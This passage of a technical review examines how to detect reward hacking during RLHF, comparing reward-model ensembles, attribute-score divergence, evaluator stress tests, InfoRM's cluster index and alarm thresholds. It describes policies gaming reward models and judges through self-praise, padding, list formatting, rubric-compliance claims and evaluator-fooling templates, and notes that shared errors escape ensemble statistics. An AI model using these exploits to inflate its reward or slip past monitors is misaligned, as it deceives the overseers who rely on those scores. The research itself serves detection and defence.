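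*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models learned from those labels, with different random seeds for the new output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

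With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single reward model, and by about 75 percent when labels were noisy. Neither cautious rule over-optimized, but the mean did with noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

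The plot of variance among the five members during PPO is more relevant to a warning signal. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. When the reward included a penalty on the variance, it rose by only about 20 percent with noisy labels. So disagreement among learned reward models grows under optimization, whereas the scores from the learned attribute heads in the runs by Yuan and colleagues rose together. With the variance penalty but no KL penalty, some over-optimization remained even though the variance barely rose, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors the members shared.

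Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and came to a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

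The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers had pairs of reward models rank five answers to each prompt, and the average correlation between the rankings fell as training went on. The correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak and was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

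This is good evidence that optimization makes reward models disagree more, but it may not show that disagreement detects hacking. A weak KL penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so disagreement may mostly track that distance, which a developer can already measure. Neither project set a threshold on disagreement or measured how early it rose.

Ensembles were more useful as rewards when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit data, summaries chosen by the mean score of such an ensemble beat the reference policy's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for single models. In reinforcement learning, the larger evaluation model's score fell during training when the reward came from many of the single models and some of the ensembles that differed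 only in fine-tuning. With different pretraining seeds, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. The evaluation model detected less hacking than a prompted language model that had never seen the preference data, much as the related judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* understated the damage.

### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that policies developed under every member of an ensemble:

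- A dialogue assistant began to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- News summaries that earned a reward for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensemble disagreement did not flag these answers because all the members scored the changes as improvements. The researchers argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but poorly far from it, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

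Attribute scores might have revealed some of these exploits. A verbosity score should rise when summaries double in length, and a specificity score should fall when the numbers disappear. This is the best argument for logging attribute scores alongside an ensemble. However, Eisenstein and colleagues didn't train attribute heads, and the argument holds only if those heads would have remained accurate.

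Using members from different model families doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy on grade-school math without using the known solutions. Four prompted models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of "Yes". Accuracy improved, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had found reasoning templates that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. With a single evaluator, the templates included phrases insisting that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

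### One network with several heads

A full ensemble needs a separate network for each member. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used one network with three linear heads, trained all three to predict the same preferences, and took the lowest score as the reward. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three seeds, the shared network did about as well as three separate networks when judged by a larger gold reward model. It also took less memory and training time.

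The design is almost identical to the HelpSteer2 reward model, except that all the heads learn the same target. The disagreement between two heads is

r_i − r_j = (w_i − w_j)ᵀ f

where f is the network's internal summary of the answer and w_i and w_j are the heads' weights. If an exploit changes f by δ, the disagreement changes by (w_i − w_j)ᵀ δ. Heads that learn the same target tend to end up with similar weights, so most of the error cancels and the disagreement hardly changes. Heads for different attributes have more reason to respond differently to the same change in f, but part of that difference is legitimate.

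Ahmed and colleagues measured the final reward, not whether disagreement among the three heads revealed hacking. An older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), gives reason to doubt that it does. It tested whether an ensemble's uncertainty could identify the most useful comparisons for people to label, and reports no significant improvement from choosing comparisons this way. On synthetic data, the uncertainty predicted the model's errors only moderately well, though larger ensembles did better. Eisenstein and colleagues note that its researchers blamed the weak results on the ensemble members sharing one pretrained model.

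### Searching for answers that split the ensemble

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement to find a reward model's weaknesses before training a policy on it. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Take the reward model to attack, R₁, and a different reward model, R₂.
2. Train an adversarial policy to maximize R₁ − λR₂, with λ usually above 1, on answers that R₁ scores above the reference policy's average.
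3. Keep the answers for which this difference is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy.
4. Add about 1,000 of them to the preference data as rejected answers, retrain R₁, and repeat the attack.

Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases for three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the improved reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The procedure used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the ordinary pipeline.

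The researchers also measured how well disagreement predicted quality. Its correlation with the gold score was near zero (−0.05) on the reference policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 on the adversarial answers. This suggests that an ensemble alarm should respond only to disagreement well beyond the ordinary range. It is less clear how well such an alarm would work in a normal run, because the adversarial policy was trained to produce extreme disagreement, and a policy that simply maximizes its reward may never produce such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses answers that every reward model scores too highly.

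### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly what disagreement can and can't measure. Suppose there are J members without constant offsets, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. If D is the variance of the members' scores for one answer, then

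average of D = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

variance of the average score's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

These always add up to σ². The reason is that for any set of errors, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance around the mean. If the size of the individual errors stays fixed, any error variance that disappears from the disagreement reappears in the average score, which is the part that training exploits. For four members with σ² = 1:

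| Error correlation | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error | Limit on overstatement, best of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 2.53 |

Moving from independent errors to nearly identical ones cuts the disagreement by 90 percent, while the variance of the average's error almost quadruples. The last column applies their upper bound on the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the answer it selects. For Gaussian errors, this bound is √(2v × log K), where v is the variance of the average's error and K is the number of answers. It rises with both the number of answers and the size of the shared error. The bound covers selection among a fixed number of answers and doesn't extend to a policy that keeps changing during training.

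A drop in disagreement therefore does not rule out reward hacking. Disagreement rose in the PPO runs described earlier, presumably because the individual errors grew, but it could fall in a run where the policy settles on an error that all members share.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that no statistic computed from the ensemble's own scores can detect a shared error without further assumptions. Two cases with four members are enough to see why:

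| | True quality changes by | Every member's error changes by | Every member's score changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reward hacking | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The scores are identical in both cases, so any formula computed from them gives the same result, including the mean, the variance and the lowest score. In general, adding any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting h from every ensemble member's error leaves every score unchanged. Adding more members doesn't help, because the same substitution works for all of them.

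Attribute scores are harder to interpret than ensemble scores because each one could be wrong by a different amount. Disagreement in an ensemble shows that at least one member is wrong, since all the members estimate the same quantity. Attributes are different quantities, so their scores can diverge without any error. To treat divergence as a sign of error, the developer has to assume something about how the true attributes vary together. The developer bases that assumption on correlations measured on the reference policy's answers, and it can fail when the policy's behavior really changes.

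### What an outside reference adds

A reference that doesn't share the ensemble's error can separate the two cases. If an accurate held-out judge sees quality fall by 1 while the ensemble's score rises by 1, the gap of 2 is the shared error. In the math runs by Rentschler and Roberts, a small amount of reliable information was enough. Giving the evaluators the correct solution on 10 percent of prompts kept accuracy stable, and on 1 percent of prompts it declined only slightly. (Those solutions affected the reward, so the result concerns prevention and not an alarm.)

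Most references have errors of their own. In the table's first row, the average score's error has a variance of 0.25. If the developer measures this error against a judge whose independent errors have a variance of 0.5, the measured variance is 0.75, three times the true value. Afrin and Shihab show that the judge's noise looks exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member and doesn't change the disagreement within the ensemble.

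Two references can solve this if their errors are independent. The developer subtracts each reference from the ensemble's average and computes the covariance between the two series of gaps. Noise that affects only one reference doesn't contribute to the covariance, which comes to 0.25. But if both references make the same error as the ensemble, the gaps stay small and the method doesn't detect the error.

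Independent references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation between the evaluators' scores of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so a gap from one of them would be weak evidence about quality. Attribute scores are mainly of interest for open-ended prompts like these, where no program can check the answer.

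### Cost, false alarms and blind spots

The following table applies the error formulas to five invented situations. Every ensemble member scores helpfulness, and one of them produces the attribute scores.

| What happens during training | Ensemble disagreement | Between-attribute divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One member overrates the helpfulness of long answers | Rises | Rises only if that member supplies the attribute scores |
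| Every member overrates the helpfulness of long answers | Stays low | Rises |
| Every member overrates all attributes of confident answers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Answers become shorter and less complete, as users prefer | Stays low | Rises (false alarm) |
| Answers improve in a style that the training data lacked | May rise (false alarm) | Stays low if all attributes improve |

The second row is the strongest case for attribute scores, and the first is the strongest for an ensemble. Both signals fail in the third row. Requiring both signals before stopping a run would avoid many false alarms, because each signal's false alarms have different causes, but it would miss the exploit in the second row. It makes more sense to investigate when either signal rises.

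An ensemble takes much more compute than attribute scores, which the reward model already produces. Bukharin and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 GPU-hours and training the policy took 192. As a rough estimate, four additional reward models would add 128 GPU-hours, or 57 percent of the original total, before scoring any answers. If the extra members only monitor the run, they can score a few hundred answers at each checkpoint instead of every training answer. Varying the pretraining as well takes far more compute, unless the developer starts from language models that other organizations have already pretrained.

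Ensemble disagreement is also harder to interpret than divergence among attribute scores. High disagreement shows that some member is wrong about an answer, but not which member or what feature of the answer caused the disagreement. When helpfulness scores rise and correctness scores stay flat, a person has at least some idea of what to look for.

An ensemble is more informative if the policy trains on only one member. The unused members then act as weak held-out judges, and their disagreement with the member used for training is a form of score–judge gap. Eisenstein and colleagues found a version of this pattern with best-of-n. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the selecting model rated its chosen answers higher than models with other seeds did, so an unused member is most useful when its pretraining differs.

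### A test on the same runs

A short search found no published experiment that compares the two signals on the same training runs. The closest system is in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024). Lou, Yan and colleagues trained three reward models on HelpSteer2, each with heads that predict a mean and a variance for individual attributes. They combined the attributes into one reward per model, then measured the largest gap between the three rewards. The gaps were much larger on arithmetic prompts, chosen to be unfamiliar to the models, and the models predicted human preferences more accurately when the gaps were small. The researchers also used uncertainty to penalize answers in PPO, but they didn't track divergence among the attributes.

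Their design includes most of what a direct comparison would need. A developer could train five such models, each from a different pretrained language model and with five heads, so that every answer receives 25 scores. The developer would standardize each score against the reference policy's answers, then measure ensemble disagreement as the variance across models for one attribute and between-attribute divergence as the spread across attributes for the reward model used in training.

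The policy would train on one reward model's aggregate score while the developer records both attribute divergence and ensemble disagreement. Some runs should contain a planted error, such as a preference for long answers, that affects one model's helpfulness head, every model's helpfulness head, or every head of every model. Other runs should be healthy, including some with a real trade-off between attributes. People who don't know which run an answer came from would rate answers from each checkpoint, and a rule fixed in advance would determine from their ratings when reward hacking began.

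For a fair comparison, the developer should set each alarm's threshold so that it stops the same share of healthy runs, then compare how many hacking runs each alarm catches and how early. Twenty healthy runs and twenty hacking runs would take about 7,700 GPU-hours, based on the compute use reported by Bukharin and colleagues, and even then one false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points. The test should include the KL divergence as a third alarm, since both signals may rise simply because the policy has moved away from the reference policy.

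## When hacking raises every attribute score together

Suppose the help-desk assistant starts ending its answers with a sentence that calls the answer accurate, clear and complete, and nothing else about the answers changes. If that sentence raises the scores from the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads by similar amounts, between-attribute divergence stays close to zero. A developer can't distinguish this from a real improvement using the scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab proved for ensembles. The practical risk depends on how easily a single exploit can raise all the scores and whether a developer can catch it some other way.

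### How one exploit can raise every score

Learned attribute heads all score the same summary vector f, so one new habit that shifts f can raise every score at once. Reinforcement learning tends to favor such shifts. Write w_k for the weights of head k and v_k for the weight of attribute k in the aggregate reward. The reward then rises fastest when f moves in the direction Σ_k v_k w_k. A small step in that direction changes score j in proportion to

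v_j (w_jᵀ w_j) + Σ_{k≠j} v_k (w_jᵀ w_k)

When the heads' weights point in broadly similar directions, none of these terms is negative, so the change that raises the reward fastest also raises every attribute score. The policy can't always make that change, because it has to find text that produces it. But an exploit that every head overrates still earns more reward than one that a single head overrates by the same amount.

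The heads' weights may be similar partly because of how people rated the training answers. A rater who likes an answer overall tends to rate it higher on everything, including qualities the rater hasn't really checked, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.4 points to the average helpfulness rating, 0.3 to correctness and 0.2 to coherence, without making the answers any better. Heads that fit those ratings will learn the same bonuses. With the HelpSteer2 weights, a confident answer then gains 0.26 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.59 points of aggregate reward. Measured in HelpSteer2's standard deviations, the three bonuses are 0.31, 0.24 and 0.31. Their spread is 0.04, which is smaller than the sampling error of an average over 400 answers.

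Averaging scores from several raters reduces halo effects peculiar to one rater, but not those that most raters share, such as a liking for confident prose. A high correlation between attribute ratings doesn't prove that there is a halo effect. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness might mean only that wrong answers are rarely helpful. To find out, a developer would need to compare ratings of answers that differ only in tone.

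Language-model judges can raise every attribute score together even without shared heads. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for creative and empathetic writing that uses a single prompt to get scores for emotional connection, insight and style, with a written reason for each. A language model generates its output in order, so its praise for the first criterion can influence its score for the second. Grading each criterion in a separate call would remove that influence but take more compute. Every call would still give the same model the same response, so one persuasive sentence could still raise every score.

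An exploit that raises every score can also increase the correlation between them. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.5 under the reference policy, and half of the current policy's answers contain an exploit that adds one standard deviation to both. That adds 0.25 to each variance and 0.25 to the covariance, so the correlation rises to 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. A monitor that looks for a fall in correlation would not flag this exploit.

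### Cases in which only the total is known

The case closest to the help-desk example comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on open-ended tasks with rubrics. In early runs that focused on a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers found the exploits by reviewing answers with unusually high rewards and sorting them into recurring patterns. Two patterns, opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself, were common enough to need their own filter.

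One of Huang and colleagues' examples of self-praise is a note that the response follows the latest guidelines and explains things objectively and accurately. In a single sentence like this, a model can claim to meet several criteria at once, which is probably why the note worked. However, they report only spikes in the reward, not separate scores for the criteria, so the exploit may have raised one score a lot or all of them a little.

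Their fix was to give a flagged answer a score of zero, whatever its other merits. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer, but they don't say how often the filter was triggered. The rule for opening praise checks only the first sentence, so a compliment in the second would get through unless another rule caught it.

*AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following detailed instructions, dealt with a similar exploit, in which the policy added self-evaluations to persuade the verifier that graded it. The project tested whether reshaping the reward would reduce the hacking and whether a verifier trained for the task gave better feedback than a prompted judge.

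A fixed string inserted into an answer can also mislead a judge. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers attacks in which an optimizer searches for inserted text that steers a language-model judge to the verdict the attacker wants. Other attacks distort the judge's written reasons as well as its verdict. These attacks are deliberate rather than learned by a policy in training, and they target one overall verdict, but they show that a judge's weakness can have little to do with any particular attribute. The closest example to emerge from training is the reasoning templates in the math runs by Rentschler and Roberts, where the reward was also a single judgment, of correctness.

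### Cases with separate scores

*OPD Before RL* (2026) provides better evidence that an exploit can satisfy a whole rubric. The paper proposes a different way to prepare a policy for rubric-based training and compares it with the usual method of fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. The policy trained the usual way increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric asked for. By step 600, all eight of its answers received full credit on 41.2 percent of prompts.

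Full credit means that the judge was satisfied on every criterion, so we know the separate scores in these groups even without a table of them. Some of the answers may have deserved full marks. But a divergence monitor can't compute a within-prompt correlation for these groups, because the scores on each criterion don't vary between answers. The rubric can't rank the eight answers either, though a length penalty or another part of the reward still might.

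To measure the effect of the claims, the researchers searched for phrases that asserted correctness or compliance with the rubric, then had Qwen3-32B regrade the answers that contained them. The new instructions told the judge not to reward a claim by itself. For criteria about content, the judge had to quote the lines that supported its score, and a further step checked those lines. This method targets the error directly and keeps the rubric's criteria and weights unchanged, but the phrase search finds only the kinds of claims that somebody has thought to look for.

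Among these cases, only the runs by Yuan and colleagues have separate scores from learned heads, and no outside judge checked whether the joint rise in those scores reflected real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues did have an outside comparison, in which the trained policy did worse, but scores on some kinds of criteria had not improved in that run.

None of these cases has both a separate curve for each attribute score and an independent measure of quality. Researchers also found most of these exploits by reading answers that scored suspiciously well, so a joint exploit that raised the reward less could easily go unnoticed. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how common joint rises are.

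### Whether training on several attributes prevents the problem

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, since they expect hacking to be harder when a model has to balance several attributes. Their argument is reasonable when an exploit affects only one attribute. For example, an answer padded with invented details may get a high score from a head trained on helpfulness ratings but a low score for correctness.

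They trained their joint reward model, which has a comparison head and attribute heads on one network, on Skywork80K comparisons and HelpSteer2 attribute ratings. To test it, they used PPO with no KL penalty to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human judgment. They also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt.

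The gold score rose steadily with the joint model but fell during PPO with ODIN's reward model, which separates quality from length. In another experiment, where the comparisons and the prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, the gold score kept rising with the joint model. With an ordinary comparison model, it rose slowly and then declined while the training score kept climbing, which is the classic pattern of reward hacking.

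GPT-4o also compared answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. One of the opposing policies was trained with GRM, a reward model that is also trained to generate text while it learns to score. The percentages show how often the policy trained with the joint model won, tied or lost.

| Data for the joint reward model | Opponent's reward model | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | Ordinary comparison model | 75.7 | 0.5 | 23.8 |
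| | GRM | 69.5 | 0.4 | 30.1 |
| 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | Ordinary comparison model | 71.3 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| | GRM | 65.7 | 0.7 | 33.6 |

These are large differences, and leaving out the KL penalty made the PPO test harder. But the policy in the table was trained on the comparison head alone. Training the attribute heads had already shaped the shared network, but their scores weren't part of the reward, so the policy never had to balance them. Averaging all the heads into the reward worked about as well in PPO. The benefit therefore seems to come from a better network rather than from forcing the policy to improve on every attribute.

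A baseline that averaged a comparison model with a separately trained attribute model tests the balancing argument more directly. Its gold score rose steadily in PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the comparison model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attribute model.

We also can't tell from the experiments whether a shared error raised the attribute scores together. The published curves show the total training score and the gold score, but not the score for each attribute. The gold model is also a learned reward model, and when the comparisons came from Unified-Feedback, it had been trained on the same dataset as the models it was checking, so it could easily share some of their errors. GPT-4o is more independent, but it was instructed to consider the level of detail, which might favor padding. It also compared trained policies only with each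 other, so a policy could win by hacking less than the other.

#### A theorem that predicts a joint rise

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let r_s be the score from the comparison head and r_m the average of the attribute heads' scores. Provided that attribute ratings and overall preferences are positively related, among other conditions, there are constants c and ε such that every answer satisfies

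r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

They conclude that a high comparison score ensures a respectable level of quality on the attributes. But r_m is what the attribute heads predict, and the heads can be wrong. Suppose c is 0.6, ε is 0.5 and an exploit raises the comparison score from 1 to 4. The minimum for the average attribute score then rises from 0.1 to 1.9, even if the answer is worse than before. If ε is small enough for the bound to mean much, the theorem predicts the very pattern that a divergence monitor can't detect. (If ε is large, the theorem says very little.)

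If the optimists are right, multi-attribute training would remove many of the exploits that only some heads overrate, which are the ones that make attribute scores diverge. More of the remaining exploits would be ones that all the heads overrate, so reward hacking could become rarer while the divergence signal caught a smaller share of it. Wang and colleagues describe something similar when developers repeatedly repair an evaluator and train against it again. The policy adapts to each repair, and the policy and evaluator often settle on shared blind spots.

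### Evaluator stress tests

Alternatively, developers can edit the policy's answers and check which edits change the scores. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes *Evaluator Stress Tests*, a method by Shihab and colleagues that makes controlled edits during training. Some edits change only the formatting, while others damage the meaning. If the evaluator's score changes a lot when the formatting changes but little when the meaning is damaged, its recent gains probably don't reflect better answers.

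For attribute scores, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take a few hundred answers from the current checkpoint.
2. Make one copy of each with the suspected exploit removed and the information unchanged.
3. Make another copy with the style unchanged and an important fact made false.
4. Score all three versions on every attribute.
5. Compare the effects with those of similar edits to the reference policy's answers.

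The help-desk assistant might produce these invented averages:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Without the self-praise | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| With an important fact made false | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Removing an empty sentence lowers the correctness score by 0.5 points, while making the answer wrong lowers it by only 0.1. All three scores have the same problem, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The stress test works because we know, independently of the scores, that an edit that leaves the answer's information unchanged also leaves its correctness unchanged. Any drop in the correctness score after such an edit must therefore be a scoring error.

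That reasoning is weaker for other attributes. Turning a long paragraph into a list may make an answer more helpful, so a rise in the helpfulness score after such an edit isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone needs to check that the edits do what they should, especially if a language model writes them. The developer also has to guess which features to vary, and a policy that has learned to state falsehoods confidently would pass any test of formatting. The copy with the false fact helps here because a correctness score that barely drops is untrustworthy whatever the exploit is.

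Wang and colleagues rate the amount of computation the method needs as medium and describe its scope as surface features, such as formatting and length. They say it flags checkpoints where score gains come from gaming the evaluator, but give no detection or false-alarm rate. The method has the advantage of needing only the scores, so it works even when the developer can access the judge only through a paid service.

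### InfoRM's Cluster Separation Index

Another approach is to ignore the scores and look at where the answers fall inside a reward model. The outlier monitor described earlier, based on the Mahalanobis distance, grew out of *InfoRM* (2024), by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, which proposed a simpler measure. To form its narrow layer, S, InfoRM's training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y records which answer people preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The second term penalizes details that don't help to predict preferences, and β sets how strongly, so ordinary answers end up close together in the layer.

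The *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI) measures how far the policy's answers have moved away from the reference policy's answers in that layer:

1. Group the current policy's answers with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know in advance how many there are.
2. For each cluster i, compute the center and its distance d_i to the nearest answer from the reference policy.
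3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers n_i in the cluster, and add the results: CSI = Σ_i n_i × d_i.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 50. If 20 of them later form a new cluster at a distance of 6, the CSI rises to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160. Because the index is a sum, the developer should use the same number of answers each time.

Miao and colleagues tested the CSI on 7-billion-parameter dialogue models trained with PPO. With a standard reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while with InfoRM it remained much lower. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 54.5 percent of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12.0 percent, with ties in the rest. The policy with the lower CSI was therefore also better, although the comparisons used each method's best settings and may not come from the same runs as the CSI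 curves.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a lead time. The researchers match the jump to the appearance of outliers in InfoRM's own layer, not to a separately measured fall in quality. They call the detection timely in their results but concede some delay in their limitations. GPT-4's labels link outliers to reward hacking in individual answers, but the instructions it was given described fairly obvious failures, such as excessive caution, ignoring the request, or long stretches of repetitive, meaningless text. A decent answer that ends with one sentence of self-praise might not shift far enough in that layer to count as an outlier.

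The halo effect could also be a problem for InfoRM. If raters reward a confident tone, the tone helps predict their preferences, so InfoRM's layer would keep it. The policy's answers would then stand out only if their tone were much more confident than that of the reference policy's answers. A real improvement in an unfamiliar style could stand out too.

To use the CSI, a developer with attribute heads mainly needs to add a second reward model, because the CSI requires InfoRM's layer. The policy can still train on any reward, so the developer can run InfoRM on a sample of answers at each checkpoint and keep its score out of the reward. Wang and colleagues describe another check that requires no extra model and hardly any computation. It tracks the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops sharply during reward hacking, apparently because the policy stops using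 much of the prompt and falls back on a template.

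## Setting an alarm, testing it and acting on it

The spread of attribute scores, the score–judge gap and the CSI each give the developer a number at every checkpoint, but none sets a threshold for stopping the run. To choose one, the developer needs runs with known outcomes. The developer also has to count false alarms, which is easy to neglect.

### Thresholds from runs with a known outcome

A useful *clean run* has the same prompts, scores and settings as the planned run, and its answers improve without hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* produced such runs for its coding task by closing the loophole. A run in which the policy hardly changes is a poor substitute, because a threshold based on it would flag ordinary learning. Miao and colleagues base their outlier cutoff on the reference policy's answers, which have the same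 weakness.

A long run gives the alarm many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 40 checks have a 33 percent chance of producing at least one. It is therefore better to set the threshold for the whole run. Write s(t) for the divergence at check t, and compute for each clean run

A = max over t of min( s(t), s(t−1) )

A is the highest level that the signal sustained for two checks in a row. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest A among n clean runs, the next clean run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, as long as that run resembles the others. Nineteen clean runs give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and four give 20 percent. With several signals, the developer can put them on a common scale and apply the same rule to the largest.

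Requiring two checks in a row protects against isolated spikes, and so does smoothing, but both delay the alarm. In this invented run, the threshold is 0.15:

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score–judge gap | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Average of the last three checks | – | – | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

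A rule that reacts to any single check raises an alarm at step 40 because of a spike. Either precaution alone moves the alarm to step 120, and both together move it to step 140. If human ratings show that the answers began to get worse at step 130, the alarm comes 10 steps before the decline with one precaution and 10 steps after it with both. The threshold should therefore come from clean runs processed with the same smoothing. The smoothing must also use only past checks, since a live monitor has no future ones.

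The developer should then test the finished rule on other runs, both clean and hacked, and report the share of clean runs that it stops, the share of hacked runs that it misses, and the lead times in the hacked runs that it catches. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a rule stops none of 20 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The onset of hacking should be determined from evidence that the alarm doesn't use, such as blind human ratings. If the score–judge gap defines the onset, an alarm based on the same gap will look well timed for that reason alone.

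Lead times also vary because hacking starts at different steps, even in repeated runs of the same recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and defined the onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. When they used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others with the same recipe, the estimate was off by 24 percent on average, or 47 steps for an onset at step 200.

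### Limits for each attribute

Setting a separate limit for each score is an older idea. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. Their reward combined METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, with an intent score, which measures whether the two replies have the same purpose, such as asking or informing.

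The researchers first trained policies on one score at a time, either METEOR or intent, with no KL penalty. As each score rose, an average of other text-quality metrics improved and then declined. They call the score at which the decline begins the *proxy point*. Next, they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points, and they attribute this difference to the correlation between the scores. This makes sense because a policy that optimizes only METEOR also changes its intent score. The METEOR proxy point therefore depends on the intent scores reached during that training, and a policy trained on both scores will reach other combinations.

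Moskovitz and colleagues built the limits into training instead of using them as alarms. Their objective is

max over policies, min over μ: v₀ + Σ_i μ_i × (v_i − θ_i)

where v_i is the average of score i, θ_i is its proxy point and μ_i is a weight that changes during training. The term v₀ keeps the policy close to the original model, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method with a single reward model. A weight rises while its score is below the proxy point and falls once the score passes it. In the version with weights between −1 and 1, a score that stays too high eventually counts against the policy.

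Finding the proxy points takes several complete runs or a search during one run, and both require measuring quality repeatedly, independently of the reward. The evidence comes from one small model, two scores and automatic metrics instead of human judgments, but it is still a good reason not to set alarm limits from runs that optimize one attribute at a time. The clean runs should use the same scores and weights as the planned run. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that early stopping is awkward with several scores, because each one stops being useful at a different point.

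### Testing detectors with planted biases

In ordinary runs, nobody knows exactly when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by planting a known bias in the reward. In its environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer against a rubric, and another checks for an irrelevant feature, such as a favored word. The policy's reward is

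biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four biases (favored words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format) on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. Six of the eight settings led to reward hacking. Polite phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench did not, probably because the policy rarely produced them by chance.

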